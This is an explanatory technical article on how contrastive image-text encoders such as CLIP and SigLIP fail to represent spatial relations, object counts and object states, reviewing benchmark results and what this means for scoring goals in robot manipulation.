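# What contrastive image-text encoders miss: spatial relations, counts and small changes of state, and the effect on goal scoring in robot manipulation

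## How a contrastive encoder scores an image against a sentence

A contrastive image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a fixed-length vector, called an embedding. Training gives matching images and sentences similar embeddings and mismatched ones dissimilar embeddings. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), and Google's SigLIP family is another. People use these encoders to search photographs by description and to sort images into categories named in words. Roboticists also use them to judge how close a robot is to finishing a task.

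Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put the block left of the bowl. After the arm moves, a camera takes a picture, and a frozen encoder (one whose weights no longer change) has to produce a score that shows whether the block is in the right place. The picture contains a block and a bowl either way, so the score is useful only if it changes when the two objects trade places.

### From pixels and words to one number

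The image network first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. The standard version of SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) uses a picture 256 pixels on a side and patches 16 pixels on a side, which makes 256 patches. The network computes a vector for each patch, called a patch feature. Its layers pass information between patches, so the feature for the edge of the block can contain information about the bowl beside it.

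Pooling then combines these vectors into one embedding. For both images and text, SigLIP 2 uses attention pooling, which is roughly a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the vectors. CLIP's text network instead takes the vector at the end-of-sentence marker. With either method, a detail lost at this step cannot affect anything later.

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the image embedding *u* and the text embedding *v*:

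$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the image and sentence embeddings is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The model compares the image with the sentence only at this step. The image network runs without access to the sentence, so its embedding must already contain any detail needed to score whatever sentence it is compared with.

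### What the training loss rewards

Training works on batches of matched pairs. For a batch of *K* pairs, let *u*ᵢ be the embedding of image *i* and *v*ᵢ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length one. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, write out the contrastive loss in two halves. With slightly different letters, the image-to-text half is

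$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The numerator measures how well image *i* matches its own caption. The denominator sums the same quantity over every caption *j* in the batch, including the right one. The temperature τ is a small positive number that magnifies differences between scores. CLIP learns τ during training and caps 1/τ at 100. The fraction is the right caption's share of the total, and the loss on an image falls to zero as that share approaches one. The text-to-image half compares each caption with all the images.

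Suppose an image shows a block left of a bowl, and its similarity to its own caption is 0.30. CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 pairs, so suppose also that each of the other 32,767 captions scores 0.10. With 1/τ at 100, the loss on this image is about 0.00007, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. If the batch also contained the caption "bowl left of block", and it too scored 0.30, the right caption's share of the softmax total would drop to a half and the loss would rise to log 2, or about 0.69, roughly ten thousand times larger. Training pushes down a wrong caption's score in proportion to that caption's share, so a caption that is absent from the batch has no effect. If no other caption in the batch mentions a block and a bowl, the encoder can keep the loss on this image low without representing how the two are arranged.

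SigLIP's loss classifies every image-text pair in the batch separately as a match or not, instead of comparing captions against each other. A batch of 32,000 gives about a billion pairs. The swapped caption still affects the loss only if it is in the batch.

In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) point out that a large batch forces an encoder to make some fine distinctions, such as telling a Bernese mountain dog from other dogs when the batch contains several kinds. But they hypothesise that an encoder can reach a low loss while ignoring where things are, because two captions in one batch will hardly ever be identical except for a preposition.

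*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) supports the premise with figures from LAION-2B, a web collection of image-caption pairs. They searched it for spatial phrases, then checked samples by hand to see how many captions described a relation visible in the picture. They estimate that 0.1% do, or about 33 captions in a batch of 32,768, spread over every kind of object. About a thousand captions in the same batch would contain the word "black". Their explanation comes from the study of conversation. A person who sees a cat to the left of a dog writes "a cat and a dog", because naming the side would suggest that the side matters. Exact counts are rare for a similar reason (1.7% by the same method), since "a group of cats" is usually enough. LAION-2B is the training data of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. OpenAI has not released CLIP's own 400 million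 pairs, so the figures apply to CLIP only by analogy, though the analogy is close.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, call ignoring word order a valid shortcut. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard test collections and found that most models still matched images to captions nearly as well as before. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *A Fistful of Words*, scrambled the training data instead, which consisted of 2.9 million pairs. They left a tenth of the captions intact and reduced each of the others to at most four shuffled words, leaving out the thousand most frequent words. Accuracy on ImageNet, a test of naming the main object in a photograph, rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.1%. The gain seems to come from removing common words, not from the shuffling, but the encoder evidently did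 not need sentences to learn to name things. ImageNet does not test how objects are arranged, so the experiment does not show whether intact captions teach that too.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions including unlimited training pairs, a text encoder that gives a sentence and its swapped version the same embedding can reach the same optimum of the training objective as one that separates them. The proof shows only that such an encoder exists. Training may still produce an encoder that separates the two sentences, but the objective does not guarantee it.

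### A toy encoder that cannot tell left from right

The simplest text encoder that ignores word order adds up word vectors. In a two-dimensional example, "block" is (3, 0), "bowl" is (0, 2), and "left of", treated as one word, is (1, 1). The embedding of "block left of bowl" is their sum, (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length one. "Bowl left of block" has the same embedding, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum.

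Suppose the text encoder gives "block left of bowl" and "bowl left of block" the same embedding, (0.8, 0.6). Photograph A, with the block on the left, has the embedding (1, 0), and photograph B, with the bowl on the left, has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The image encoder has separated the two scenes, but A scores 0.80 with both sentences and B scores 0.96 with both. A robot instructed to put the block left of the bowl would therefore get a higher score for the wrong arrangement, B, and B would still score higher if the instruction were reversed. A better image encoder would not help. When all vectors have length one, the difference between an image's scores for two captions is *u* · (*v* − *v′*), where *u* is the image embedding and *v* and *v′* are the caption embeddings, and this is zero for every image when the captions share an embedding.

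Besides giving some sentences with opposite meanings the same vector, the toy model can give different vectors to sentences that mean the same thing. "Block right of bowl" means the same as "bowl left of block", but it contains "right" instead of "left", so it generally gets a different vector.

A representation like this, which records the words or objects present but not their order or arrangement, is called a bag of words. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes bag-of-words behaviour as treating objects and attributes as an unordered collection. The pseudocode in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* allows for a bag-of-words text encoder, and an early contrastive version of CLIP used one. The CLIP models in general use instead have a transformer, a network that receives each word along with its position,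 so they can give the two block-and-bowl sentences different embeddings. Testing is needed to show whether the difference is large enough to matter and whether it points towards the right photograph.

### Goal scores

A goal score is a number for how close a robot's current camera image is to a goal. Write *f* for the image encoder, *g* for the text encoder and *o* for the current image. For a goal in words, *l*, the score is the similarity score from above:

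$$\text{score}(o,l)=\cos\big(f(o),\,g(l)\big)$$

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula, and a refinement of it, to train a simulated humanoid from sentences as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For a goal in the form of a picture, *o*\*, the text encoder drops out:

$$\text{score}(o,o^{*})=\cos\big(f(o),\,f(o^{*})\big)$$

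Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, tried both sentence and picture goals, and a variant that compares changes since the starting state (delta features) instead of the states themselves. A picture goal avoids the problem with word order but not the one with pooling, since *f*(*o*) must still encode the block's position.

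Such a score is appealing because it can replace a reward that somebody would otherwise have to define. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and learns to repeat those that raise its reward. The easiest reward to define is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *MARVL* that such sparse feedback makes exploration hard, and in a long task an untrained arm hardly ever succeeds, so it has little to learn from. The alternative is a dense reward that grows with progress, for example as the gripper nears the block. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) call hand-designed dense rewards brittle in *RMTL*, and note that they depend on privileged information from the simulator, such as exact object positions, which a camera in a kitchen does not provide.

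Other ways of stating a goal also have drawbacks that a sentence avoids. A list of target coordinates requires software that estimates where every object is. A photograph of the finished scene usually requires a person to do the job first, which, as Cui and colleagues remark, defeats the purpose of having the robot.

Zhou and colleagues describe the CLIP score as a common choice for the extra, weighted reward that researchers add to the sparse one. It is also quick to compute. *Reward-Zero* (2026) reports that comparing embeddings takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, while a model that first writes a caption of the scene takes about 2 seconds. The first stage of training in Ateş and colleagues' experiments takes around 600,000 steps. At one frame per step, scoring would take about 50 minutes with the first method and two weeks with the second.

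A goal score can serve as a reward, which should rise as the scene approaches the goal, or it can be used to judge whether the task is finished, which requires a threshold that separates finished from nearly finished. Both uses compare varying images with a fixed goal, while most tests of encoders vary the caption and keep the image fixed.

### How researchers test the score

The usual test is multiple choice. The encoder scores one image against several captions and passes if the true caption scores highest. What'sUp is a set of 820 photographs of household objects that Kamath and colleagues took for their 2023 study, in which they estimate human accuracy at 100%. Each photograph has four captions that differ only in the preposition, so the chance level, meaning the accuracy of blind guessing, is 25%. The chance level is 50% with two captions and 20% with five, as in the word-order tests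 of Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

Small differences from these figures mean little, because random guessing on 820 images with four options each would score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of trials. An encoder that picked "left of" for every photograph in a balanced set would also score 25%, so a score at chance level does not show that the encoder chose at random.

The wrong captions in such tests are hard negatives, which are captions, or sometimes images, that differ from the right one in a single detail. For example, Yuksekgonul and colleagues swap the two animals in "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water". Other hard negatives replace or add a word. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that ordinary training batches rarely include hard negatives, so some researchers add them on purpose.

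A multiple-choice test examines the score. To examine the embedding itself, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes frozen embeddings and detects one fact, such as whether the block is on the left. A simple probe learns a list of weights *w* and answers according to the sign of *w* · *u* plus a constant. Choosing between two captions is nearly the same operation, with *v* − *v′* in place of *w*, but a probe can use any weights, while captions offer only the directions that the text encoder produces. A probe can therefore succeed where every ordinary caption fails, which is called an access failure. In a pooling failure, a probe fails on the embedding while another probe succeeds on the patch features.

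## Evidence that the score ignores who is where

The training objective allows an encoder to ignore how objects are arranged, but that does not prove that CLIP does so. In 2022 and 2023, four research groups tested CLIP by changing only the arrangement of objects, and it performed close to chance each time. Garg and Shani (2026) later found, in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, that CLIP's text vector retains less about spatial relations than a plain count of the words in the sentence.

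Yuksekgonul and colleagues state the bag-of-words view most directly. They say a model behaves like a bag of words when it understands relations poorly, attaches attributes to the wrong objects and is largely insensitive to word order. If CLIP is such a model, it should do well when the wrong caption names an object or colour not in the picture. It should fail when the wrong caption rearranges the right words or changes only the relation, because a list of the objects in a picture doesn't show which one is on the left.

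### Two captions with the same words

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions. The two captions contain the same words in a different order, so a model that ignores word order cannot tell them apart. For example, one item pairs "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" with "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". Four specialists in vision and language wrote the captions and chose the photographs.

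An item gets a point on the text score if the correct caption scores higher than the wrong one for both photographs, and a point on the image score if the correct photograph scores higher than the wrong one for both captions. Random guessing gets each of these points 25% of the time. The group score requires both, so both correct pairings must outscore both wrong ones. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four pairings, 4 meet that condition, so the chance level is one in six, or 16.67%.

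This test used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which cuts pictures into 32-pixel patches and appears in most of the studies below. It had a text score of 30.75%, an image score of 10.50% and a group score of 8.00%. Crowd workers, who judged one caption and one photograph at a time, reached 89.50%, 88.50% and 85.50%. No model in the study beat chance on the group score, not even those that process the image and words together before scoring them.

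CLIP's small margin over guessing on the text score comes mostly from 26 unusual items in which the swap changes what the words mean, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". CLIP got 81% of those right. Without them, its text score is about 27%, which is within the range expected from guessing.

The image score is more revealing, because it is far below chance. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the embeddings of the two photographs and *v*₁ and *v*₂ those of their captions. A point on the image score requires

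$$(u_1-u_2)\cdot v_1>0\quad\text{and}\quad(u_1-u_2)\cdot v_2<0$$

If the two captions have almost the same embedding, these two products almost always have the same sign. One photograph then scores higher with both captions, as photograph B did in the toy example, so the image score approaches zero instead of 25%. The image score is the more relevant of the two results for a robot, because a goal score also compares different pictures with one fixed sentence.

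Some Winoground items use two pictures from the same photo series, usually with the same people, a similar background and similar light. This group is small, but it is the part of Winoground closest to the robot's situation, because frames from a robot's fixed camera resemble each other in the same way. On these items CLIP had an image score of 0%, compared with 91% for humans.

Winoground is imperfect evidence about word order. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) note in *Why is Winoground Hard?* that some items also require non-literal reading or understanding symbolic pictures such as children's drawings. A model can fail these items for reasons unrelated to who is where.

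### Ruling out a failure to recognise the objects

In *ReCLIP*, Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022) wanted to use CLIP to find the object that a phrase refers to, such as one cat among several. Before relying on it for phrases about position, they tested separately whether it could recognise objects and whether it could locate them, using generated scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders in eight colours. In the spatial test, CLIP had to choose between a caption such as "A blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same caption with "right". Other pairs tested in front and behind. In the control test, the captions only listed objects, and the wrong caption replaced one of them with an object that was not in the scene.

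Both tests have a chance level of 50%. Across six versions of CLIP, accuracy ranged from 43% to 53% on the spatial test and from 90% to 96% on the control. When Subramanian and colleagues reversed the task, giving CLIP one caption and two images, accuracy was 49% to 52% on the spatial test and 94% to 97% on the control. Each test had between 227 and 295 items, so guessing would usually score between about 44% and 56%. No version, including the largest, did better than guessing on the spatial test.

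In the control, CLIP identified the blue sphere and the red cylinder, so trouble with computer-drawn shapes does not explain why it gave no useful score for their positions. A bag-of-words model would produce the same pattern, because it can detect a wrong object but ignores word order. Subramanian and colleagues stopped using CLIP for relations and wrote rules instead. For example, one object is left of another if the centre of its bounding box is further left.

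Coloured shapes on a plain background differ greatly from ordinary photographs, however, and a few hundred items give little information about individual relations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues addressed both limits with ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. The relation test uses photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled the objects, their attributes and their relations. They cropped each photograph to two related objects and paired it with a true caption and one with the objects swapped, such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". The test has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations, and chance accuracy is 50%.

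CLIP averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs such as "eating". The spatial average gives every relation equal weight, so "beneath", with 10 cases and 80% accuracy, counts as much as "to the left of", with 7,741 cases and 49%. Weighting every case equally lowers the average to about 50%.

ARO also tests whether a model attaches attributes to the right objects, with pairs like "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP scored 62%, where chance is again 50%. This result fits the bag-of-words view, since both captions contain the same two objects and two attributes.

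### What shuffled captions show

The third part of ARO tests word order in general. CLIP had to pick the original caption from five, where the other four had the same words in different orders. For example, "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" became "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". Chance is 20%, and CLIP chose the original 46.0% of the time for captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and 59.5% of the time for those from Flickr30k, a similar collection.

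CLIP did two to three times better than chance, whereas a strict bag of words would give all five captions the same score. Its text encoder is therefore clearly sensitive to word order to some degree. Yuksekgonul and colleagues take these results as a sign of little or no preference for well-formed sentences, which is too strong for CLIP. But an encoder could also do well on this test by giving garbled sentences lower scores with any picture. That would not help it tell "block left of bowl" from "bowl left of block", because both are good English.

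The retrieval experiment mentioned earlier, in which every caption in a collection was shuffled, supports the same conclusion. With intact captions, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of 5,000 COCO photographs. With all the words shuffled, the figure was 34.1%. On 1,000 Flickr30k photographs, it fell from 78.4% to 58.7%. Two of the other three models lost less, and the paper describes the losses of most models as marginal. CLIP lost between a quarter and a third of its accuracy, so it made some use of word order, but it still picked the right caption from among thousands for about a third of the COCO photographs without any usable word order. When each COCO photograph was cut into nine tiles and the tiles were shuffled, CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 28.4% of them.

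### Photographs that differ only in position

ARO uses unstaged photographs, in which cups are usually on tables. What'sUp, a set of 820 household photographs by Kamath and colleagues, removes this regularity by showing each pair of objects in four arrangements, photographed with a tripod to keep the view steady. In half of the set, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the other half, two objects of more similar size stand on a black tabletop, one in front of, behind, left of or right of the other. The second half resembles the view from a camera above a robot's workbench.

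CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption out of four for 31.0% of the photographs, where chance is 25% and the human estimate is 100%. The larger CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 26.1%. The best of the 18 models, which its developers had fine-tuned to answer questions about images, scored 47.8%. Kamath and colleagues also drew two larger sets from existing collections, with two captions per image and a chance level of 50%. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored about 47% on both, and people scored 97% and 99%.

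The results for pairs of photographs suggest that CLIP's score does not depend on position, even though its 31.0% accuracy on 820 photographs is higher than guessing would usually produce. Kamath and colleagues counted how often a model was right about both photographs in an opposed pair, such as a mug on a table and the same mug under it. Independent guesses would succeed on 6.3% of pairs. CLIP ViT-B/32 succeeded on 0.5% of pairs in the first half of the set and 1.0% in the second, and it never got all four arrangements of two objects right. If the score depended on the position of the mug, correct answers would tend to come in pairs. A rate this far below chance means that CLIP mostly chose the same caption for both photographs, which could be right for at most one of them.

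They also added a colour control, editing the photographs to make an object red, yellow, green or blue and offering four captions that differed only in the colour. Four CLIP-based models all scored 100%. A bag-of-words model would succeed here too, because only one object was recoloured and the model doesn't have to link "red" to a particular object.

The colour photographs also made it possible to compare image embeddings. If an encoder represents "on" in the same way for every object, then taking the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracting that of a mug under the table and adding that of a bowl under the table should give roughly the embedding of a bowl on the table. This worked for 61% of the analogies about colour but only 9% of those about position, which is below chance with four candidates to choose from. The difference between the two mug photographs was probably too small or too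 inconsistent to move the result away from the bowl under the table.

One experiment by Kamath and colleagues goes against the general pattern. Two versions of OpenCLIP averaged 52%, against a chance level of 50%, when they had to tell which of two objects was "behind" the other, but 67% when the captions said "in the background" instead. The word "background" appears in 0.84% of LAION-2B captions, about four times as often as all the spatial prepositions in the study combined. The researchers found no other common phrase that helped in this way, and they warn against treating rewording as a general solution. But the result shows that the score can depend on depth when the training captions mention it often enough.

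### What CLIP's text vector retains

All these tests measure the final score, which depends on both an image embedding and a text embedding, so either could be at fault. Kamath, Hessel and Chang examined the text side in a second 2023 paper, *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*. They trained models to reconstruct a caption from its single text vector, without the image. Reconstruction from CLIP's vectors fell short on captions that involve negation, counts or relations between objects. They concluded that a model can match a relation to a picture only if the relation is recoverable from the text vector, though this doesn't guarantee a correct match.

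Garg and Shani measured this loss more exactly. Their benchmark, CASP-VL, starts from Visual Genome's scene graphs, which are structured lists of the objects in a photograph with their attributes and relations. They changed a single entry in a graph, then used the same template to turn the original and changed versions into captions. For example, "A light is outside a shop" might become "A light is inside a shop." The benchmark has 1,491 captions with a changed relation and 2,400 with a changed colour. Most captions have five sentences, and a relation edit affects only one.

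They first measured how far an edit moves CLIP's text state, the vector at the end-of-sentence marker from which CLIP computes the text embedding. The average cosine between the original and edited states was 0.992 (about 7 degrees) for a changed relation and 0.943 (about 19 degrees) for a changed colour. The comparison slightly favours colour, because about a fifth of the colour edits affect more than one sentence.

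A small movement could still be informative if it always went in a consistent direction. To check, Garg and Shani defined a measure called Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability, or EICS. They trained a probe to predict the relation from the text states of original captions only. Then they gave it the edited captions, from images it had not seen, and counted how often it predicted the new relation. With *h*(*x̃*) for the text state of an edited caption, *ỹ* for the new relation and *C* for the number of possible answers,

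$$\text{EICS}=\Pr\big[\text{probe}(h(\tilde{x}))=\tilde{y}\big]-\frac{1}{C}$$

A probe with chance accuracy has an EICS of zero. There are 16 relations and 12 colours, so a perfect probe would score 0.938 on relations and 0.917 on colours.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on word counts (a bag of words). This probe does not reach these maximums, because a five-sentence caption mentions several relations and the counts do not show which one is the target. On colours, CLIP's EICS was 0.312, or 94% of the 0.332 from word counts. On relations, it was 0.070, only 19% of the 0.372 from word counts. The probe on word counts identified the new relation 43% of the time and the probe on CLIP's text state 13% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

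In one run, the probe on CLIP's text states correctly identified the original relation in 50 of the test captions. After the relation word was replaced, the probe predicted the new relation for 4 of these captions and still predicted the old one for 35. So even where the text state contained the relation, replacing the word usually didn't change the probe's prediction.

When Garg and Shani trained the probe on the vectors at the relation word, EICS rose to 0.930, almost the maximum. Unsurprisingly, the text encoder still holds the word's identity at that position, but it loses most of it when it pools the caption into one vector. Averaging the vectors of all the words helps little, with an EICS of 0.093.

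A robot needs to know which object goes where as well as which relation a sentence mentions, since "block left of bowl" and "bowl left of block" mention the same relation. Garg and Shani wrote 1,280 single-sentence captions and swapped the two objects in each. A probe on CLIP's text state distinguished the original from the swapped version with 57.4% accuracy. Word counts give exactly 50%, because the two versions contain the same words. Without the relations "near", "beside" and "next to", which hold equally well in both directions, the probe's accuracy is 55.4%. Even this may overstate how well CLIP encodes order, because "cup on table" is a more usual phrase than "table on cup" and the probe could have learned to detect unusual phrases.

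### Worse than a bag of words

These results show that CLIP's text encoder is only loosely a "bag of words". The toy encoder in the previous section lost only the word order. It gave "left of" its own vector, so replacing that phrase with "right of" would have changed the sum. CLIP's text vector keeps a slight trace of the order but loses much of the information about the relation word. A robot might therefore also receive similar goal vectors for "put the block in the bowl" and "put the block beside the bowl", even though the two instructions contain different words.

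The 19% figure overstates the problem for short commands. When Garg and Shani reduced each caption to the one edited sentence, CLIP retained 52% of the word-count signal for relations and 98% for colour. The probe then identified the new relation 55% of the time, compared with 100% from word counts. Most robot instructions are a single sentence, so 52% is the better guide to how much of their relation signal CLIP retains. The gap also appeared in short, human-written descriptions from Visual Genome, where CLIP retained 31% of the signal for relations and 97% for colour, so the template sentences did not cause it.

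Confusion between near-synonyms also accounts for some of the loss. If "below", "beneath" and "under" count as one relation, and likewise "above" and "over", and "on" and "on top of", CLIP retains 60% of the word-count signal on the five-sentence captions instead of 19%. Confusing "under" with "beneath" would rarely harm a robot's performance. The remaining gap is harder to explain. A more flexible probe raised EICS on relations only from 0.066 to 0.086 in the run that tested it, and two larger CLIP models scored slightly lower than the small one. SigLIP's text state moved twice as far as CLIP's after a relation edit, but not in a direction that identified the new relation, and its EICS was only 0.038.

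A probe on text vectors does not test a goal score, so Garg and Shani also compared captions with their photographs, using up to 250 of the relation edits. The original, correct caption outscored the edited one in only 34% of cases, compared with 62% for colour edits. A result well below 50% suggests that some of the replacement words raise the score whatever the picture contains. On average, the wrong caption scored 0.0014 higher.

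CLIP does better when the wrong captions are chosen in other ways. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose wrong captions come from a language model, Garg and Shani found that the same CLIP model scored the caption with the right relation higher 69.3% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. When the wrong caption swapped two objects, the model was right 61.5% of the time. Both results are above chance, so it is not generally true that the score ignores relations entirely, but they are much lower than the 97% and 99% that people achieve on the same tasks.

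### The hardest relations

The two studies that report results by relation rank the relations' difficulty differently. The table compares CLIP's accuracy on ARO, where guessing gives 50%, with one run of Garg and Shani's probe, where guessing gives about 6%.

| Relation | ARO: accuracy (number of cases) | Garg and Shani: edited captions with the new relation identified |
|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 49% (7,741) | – |
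| to the right of | 49% (7,741) | 0 of 10 |
| on | 52% (1,684) | 1 of 17 |
| on top of | 43% (201) | 3 of 14 |
| above | 48% (269) | 4 of 19 |
| below | 56% (209) | 0 of 31 |
| beneath | 80% (10) | 0 of 16 |
| under | 64% (132) | 6 of 43 |
| inside | 50% (58) | 3 of 17 |
| in front of | 54% (588) | 4 of 19 |
| behind | 56% (574) | 6 of 21 |

The probe never identified "below", "beneath" or "right of" as the new relation, but the test set had so few of these captions that scoring zero is not clearly worse than guessing. It had no captions edited to say "left of". ARO's figures for the rarer relations are also uncertain.

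Left and right are the exception. With 7,741 cases each, guessing would almost always score between 49% and 51%, and CLIP scores in that range. The other models that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested scored between 49% and 52%, as did NegCLIP, the version of CLIP they fine-tuned on captions with swapped words. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) reports left/right scores at chance in three newer encoders, all SigLIP 2 models.

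Encoders probably do worst on left and right because the rest of the caption gives no clue to which is correct. "The cup is in the table" is odd enough that an encoder could give it a low score without using the image, but a dog can as easily be left of a sofa as right of it. Training captions also offer little help. Kamath and colleagues found "to the left of" in about 5 of every million LAION-2B captions, compared with 862 for "in front of". The instruction to put a block left of a bowl therefore relies on one of the relations CLIP has had the least opportunity to learn.

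## Evidence on counts and on the states of objects

"Two blocks" and "three blocks" differ by one word, as do "open drawer" and "closed drawer", so even an encoder that ignores word order could give these captions different scores. If CLIP also confuses counts and states, ignoring word order cannot be the only cause of its errors.

### Counting to ten

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper in which OpenAI's researchers introduced CLIP, reported that the model was quite weak at counting objects in computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. It also noted that people count reliably without expert training. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) reported a similar weakness in a variety of CLIP models, also using constructed data.

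*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss et al., 2023) measured this weakness on images from the web. Its benchmark, CountBench, has 540 images, 60 for each number from two to ten. Each image has a caption that spells out the number of objects, such as "two zebras in Cape Town". The encoder scores the image against nine versions of the caption, one for each number, and the version with the highest score counts as its answer. CLIP ViT-B/32 was right 31.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing.

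CLIP's answers were off by 1.53 on average, compared with about 2.96 for random answers and 2.22 for answering "six" every time, so its score does depend roughly on quantity. This is of limited use to a robot that must put exactly three blocks in a bowl, because the most likely wrong results are two or four blocks.

Paiss and colleagues also kept the caption fixed and compared images, as in goal scoring. They searched large sets of web images with captions such as "a photo of six dogs". For numbers above three, the five best-scoring images often showed arbitrary numbers of objects, and the same images often came up for several numbers. Written numerals caused some of the errors. One image that CLIP retrieved for "nine hearts" contained the numeral 9 and eleven hearts.

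The proposed explanation is similar to the one for position: captions rarely give exact counts, especially above six, and the nouns are usually enough to match a caption to its image.

### Training with wrong numbers

Their remedy adds a second loss to CLIP's ordinary one. For each image in a special counting set, they copy the caption and replace its number with a random wrong one, so that "five dogs" might become "eight dogs". Let *u*ₖ be the embedding of the image, *v*ₖ that of the true caption and *v′*ₖ that of the altered one. The counting loss over *N* images is

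$$L_{\text{count}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_k\cdot v_k)}{\exp(u_k\cdot v_k)+\exp(u_k\cdot v'_k)}$$

Each term equals log(1 + exp(−*u*ₖ · (*v*ₖ − *v′*ₖ))), so it falls only when the true caption's score rises relative to the altered caption's. Recognising the dogs does not lower the term, because both captions mention dogs.

Numbers in web captions often refer to ages, times or addresses, so Paiss and colleagues filtered their training images. They kept captions with a spelled-out number from two to ten, ran an object detector on each image, and discarded the image unless the number matched the count of its most common object. This left about 37,000 images for each number from two to six, but only about 1,500 for ten. These images made up one thirty-second of each training batch, and ordinary web pairs made up the rest.

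Accuracy on CountBench rose from 31.7% to 75.9%, and the average error fell to 0.49. The counting loss and the selection of training data both contributed. Further training on ordinary web data gave 32.9%, the selected images without the counting loss gave 44.3%, and the counting loss on unselected captions gave 49.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, so the encoder improved at counting without losing its ability to name objects.

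The 75.9% accuracy may overstate how well the retrained encoder would count objects on a cluttered table. The same automatic filter picked the training images and the first draft of the benchmark, and in both sets many of the images with high counts are flat, simple arrangements such as rows of icons. The improvement also requires a lot of data. *CountCLIP* (2024) repeated the method with 2,000 counting images instead of 200,000 and batches of 5 instead of 32,768, and the best of several variants raised accuracy from 27.5% to 28.9%.

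More recent encoders count better without special training. In their 2026 study, Kamath and colleagues tested OpenCLIP on 507 CountBench images with captions shortened to the form "3 light bulbs". The smallest version was right 43.4% of the time and the best 64.1%, while people were right every time. On four-way choices about position, the same encoders scored between 26% and 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Counting is a much milder weakness than position, which is consistent with more training captions mentioning counts. CountBench somewhat favors OpenCLIP because its images come from the web collection on which OpenCLIP was trained. The shortened captions were meant to limit this advantage, but they did not remove the overlap in images.

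Kamath and colleagues also compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes and amounts of training. More computation improved counting, but they extrapolate that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more. Generative models, which write an answer after processing the image and the question, count much better. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 88.0% on CountBenchQA, a question-answering test.

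### Whole, sliced and melted

*Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests object states most directly. Its dataset, ChangeIt-Frames, contains 25,735 frames from 650 instructional videos in which people cut, peel, fry or melt things. The frames cover 44 kinds of object and 96 states, such as "whole apple" and "fried bacon". For each frame, the encoder picks the best of ten descriptions. Its choice counts as correct for the object if it names the right object in any state, and as correct for the state only if it is the exact description.

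Newman and colleagues made two versions of the list of ten descriptions. The standard list has the true description, the object's other recorded states, and random descriptions of other things, which for melted chocolate might include "dirty shoe" and "raw bacon". The distractor list adds wrong descriptions of the same object written to resemble the right one, such as "solid chocolate" and "chocolate that is not melted".

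| Encoder | Object, standard list | State, standard list | Object, distractor list | State, distractor list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 91.8% | 61.4% | 92.5% | 40.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 90.6% | 60.4% | 92.5% | 37.3% |
| ALIGN | 91.0% | 62.0% | 91.8% | 40.3% |
| FLAVA | 96.6% | 63.3% | 83.7% | 56.0% |

ALIGN is a contrastive encoder from Google. FLAVA also uses patch features for matching, which Newman and colleagues suggest may explain its smaller drop.

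An encoder that recognises the object can rule out most of the ten descriptions, so the 10% expected from random guessing is too low a baseline for the 61% score. With 96 states spread over 44 objects, the standard list usually contains only one other state of the same object. An encoder that always recognised the object but guessed its state would therefore score a little under 50%. When CLIP chose the right object, it also chose the right state about 67% of the time, which is only somewhat better than guessing.

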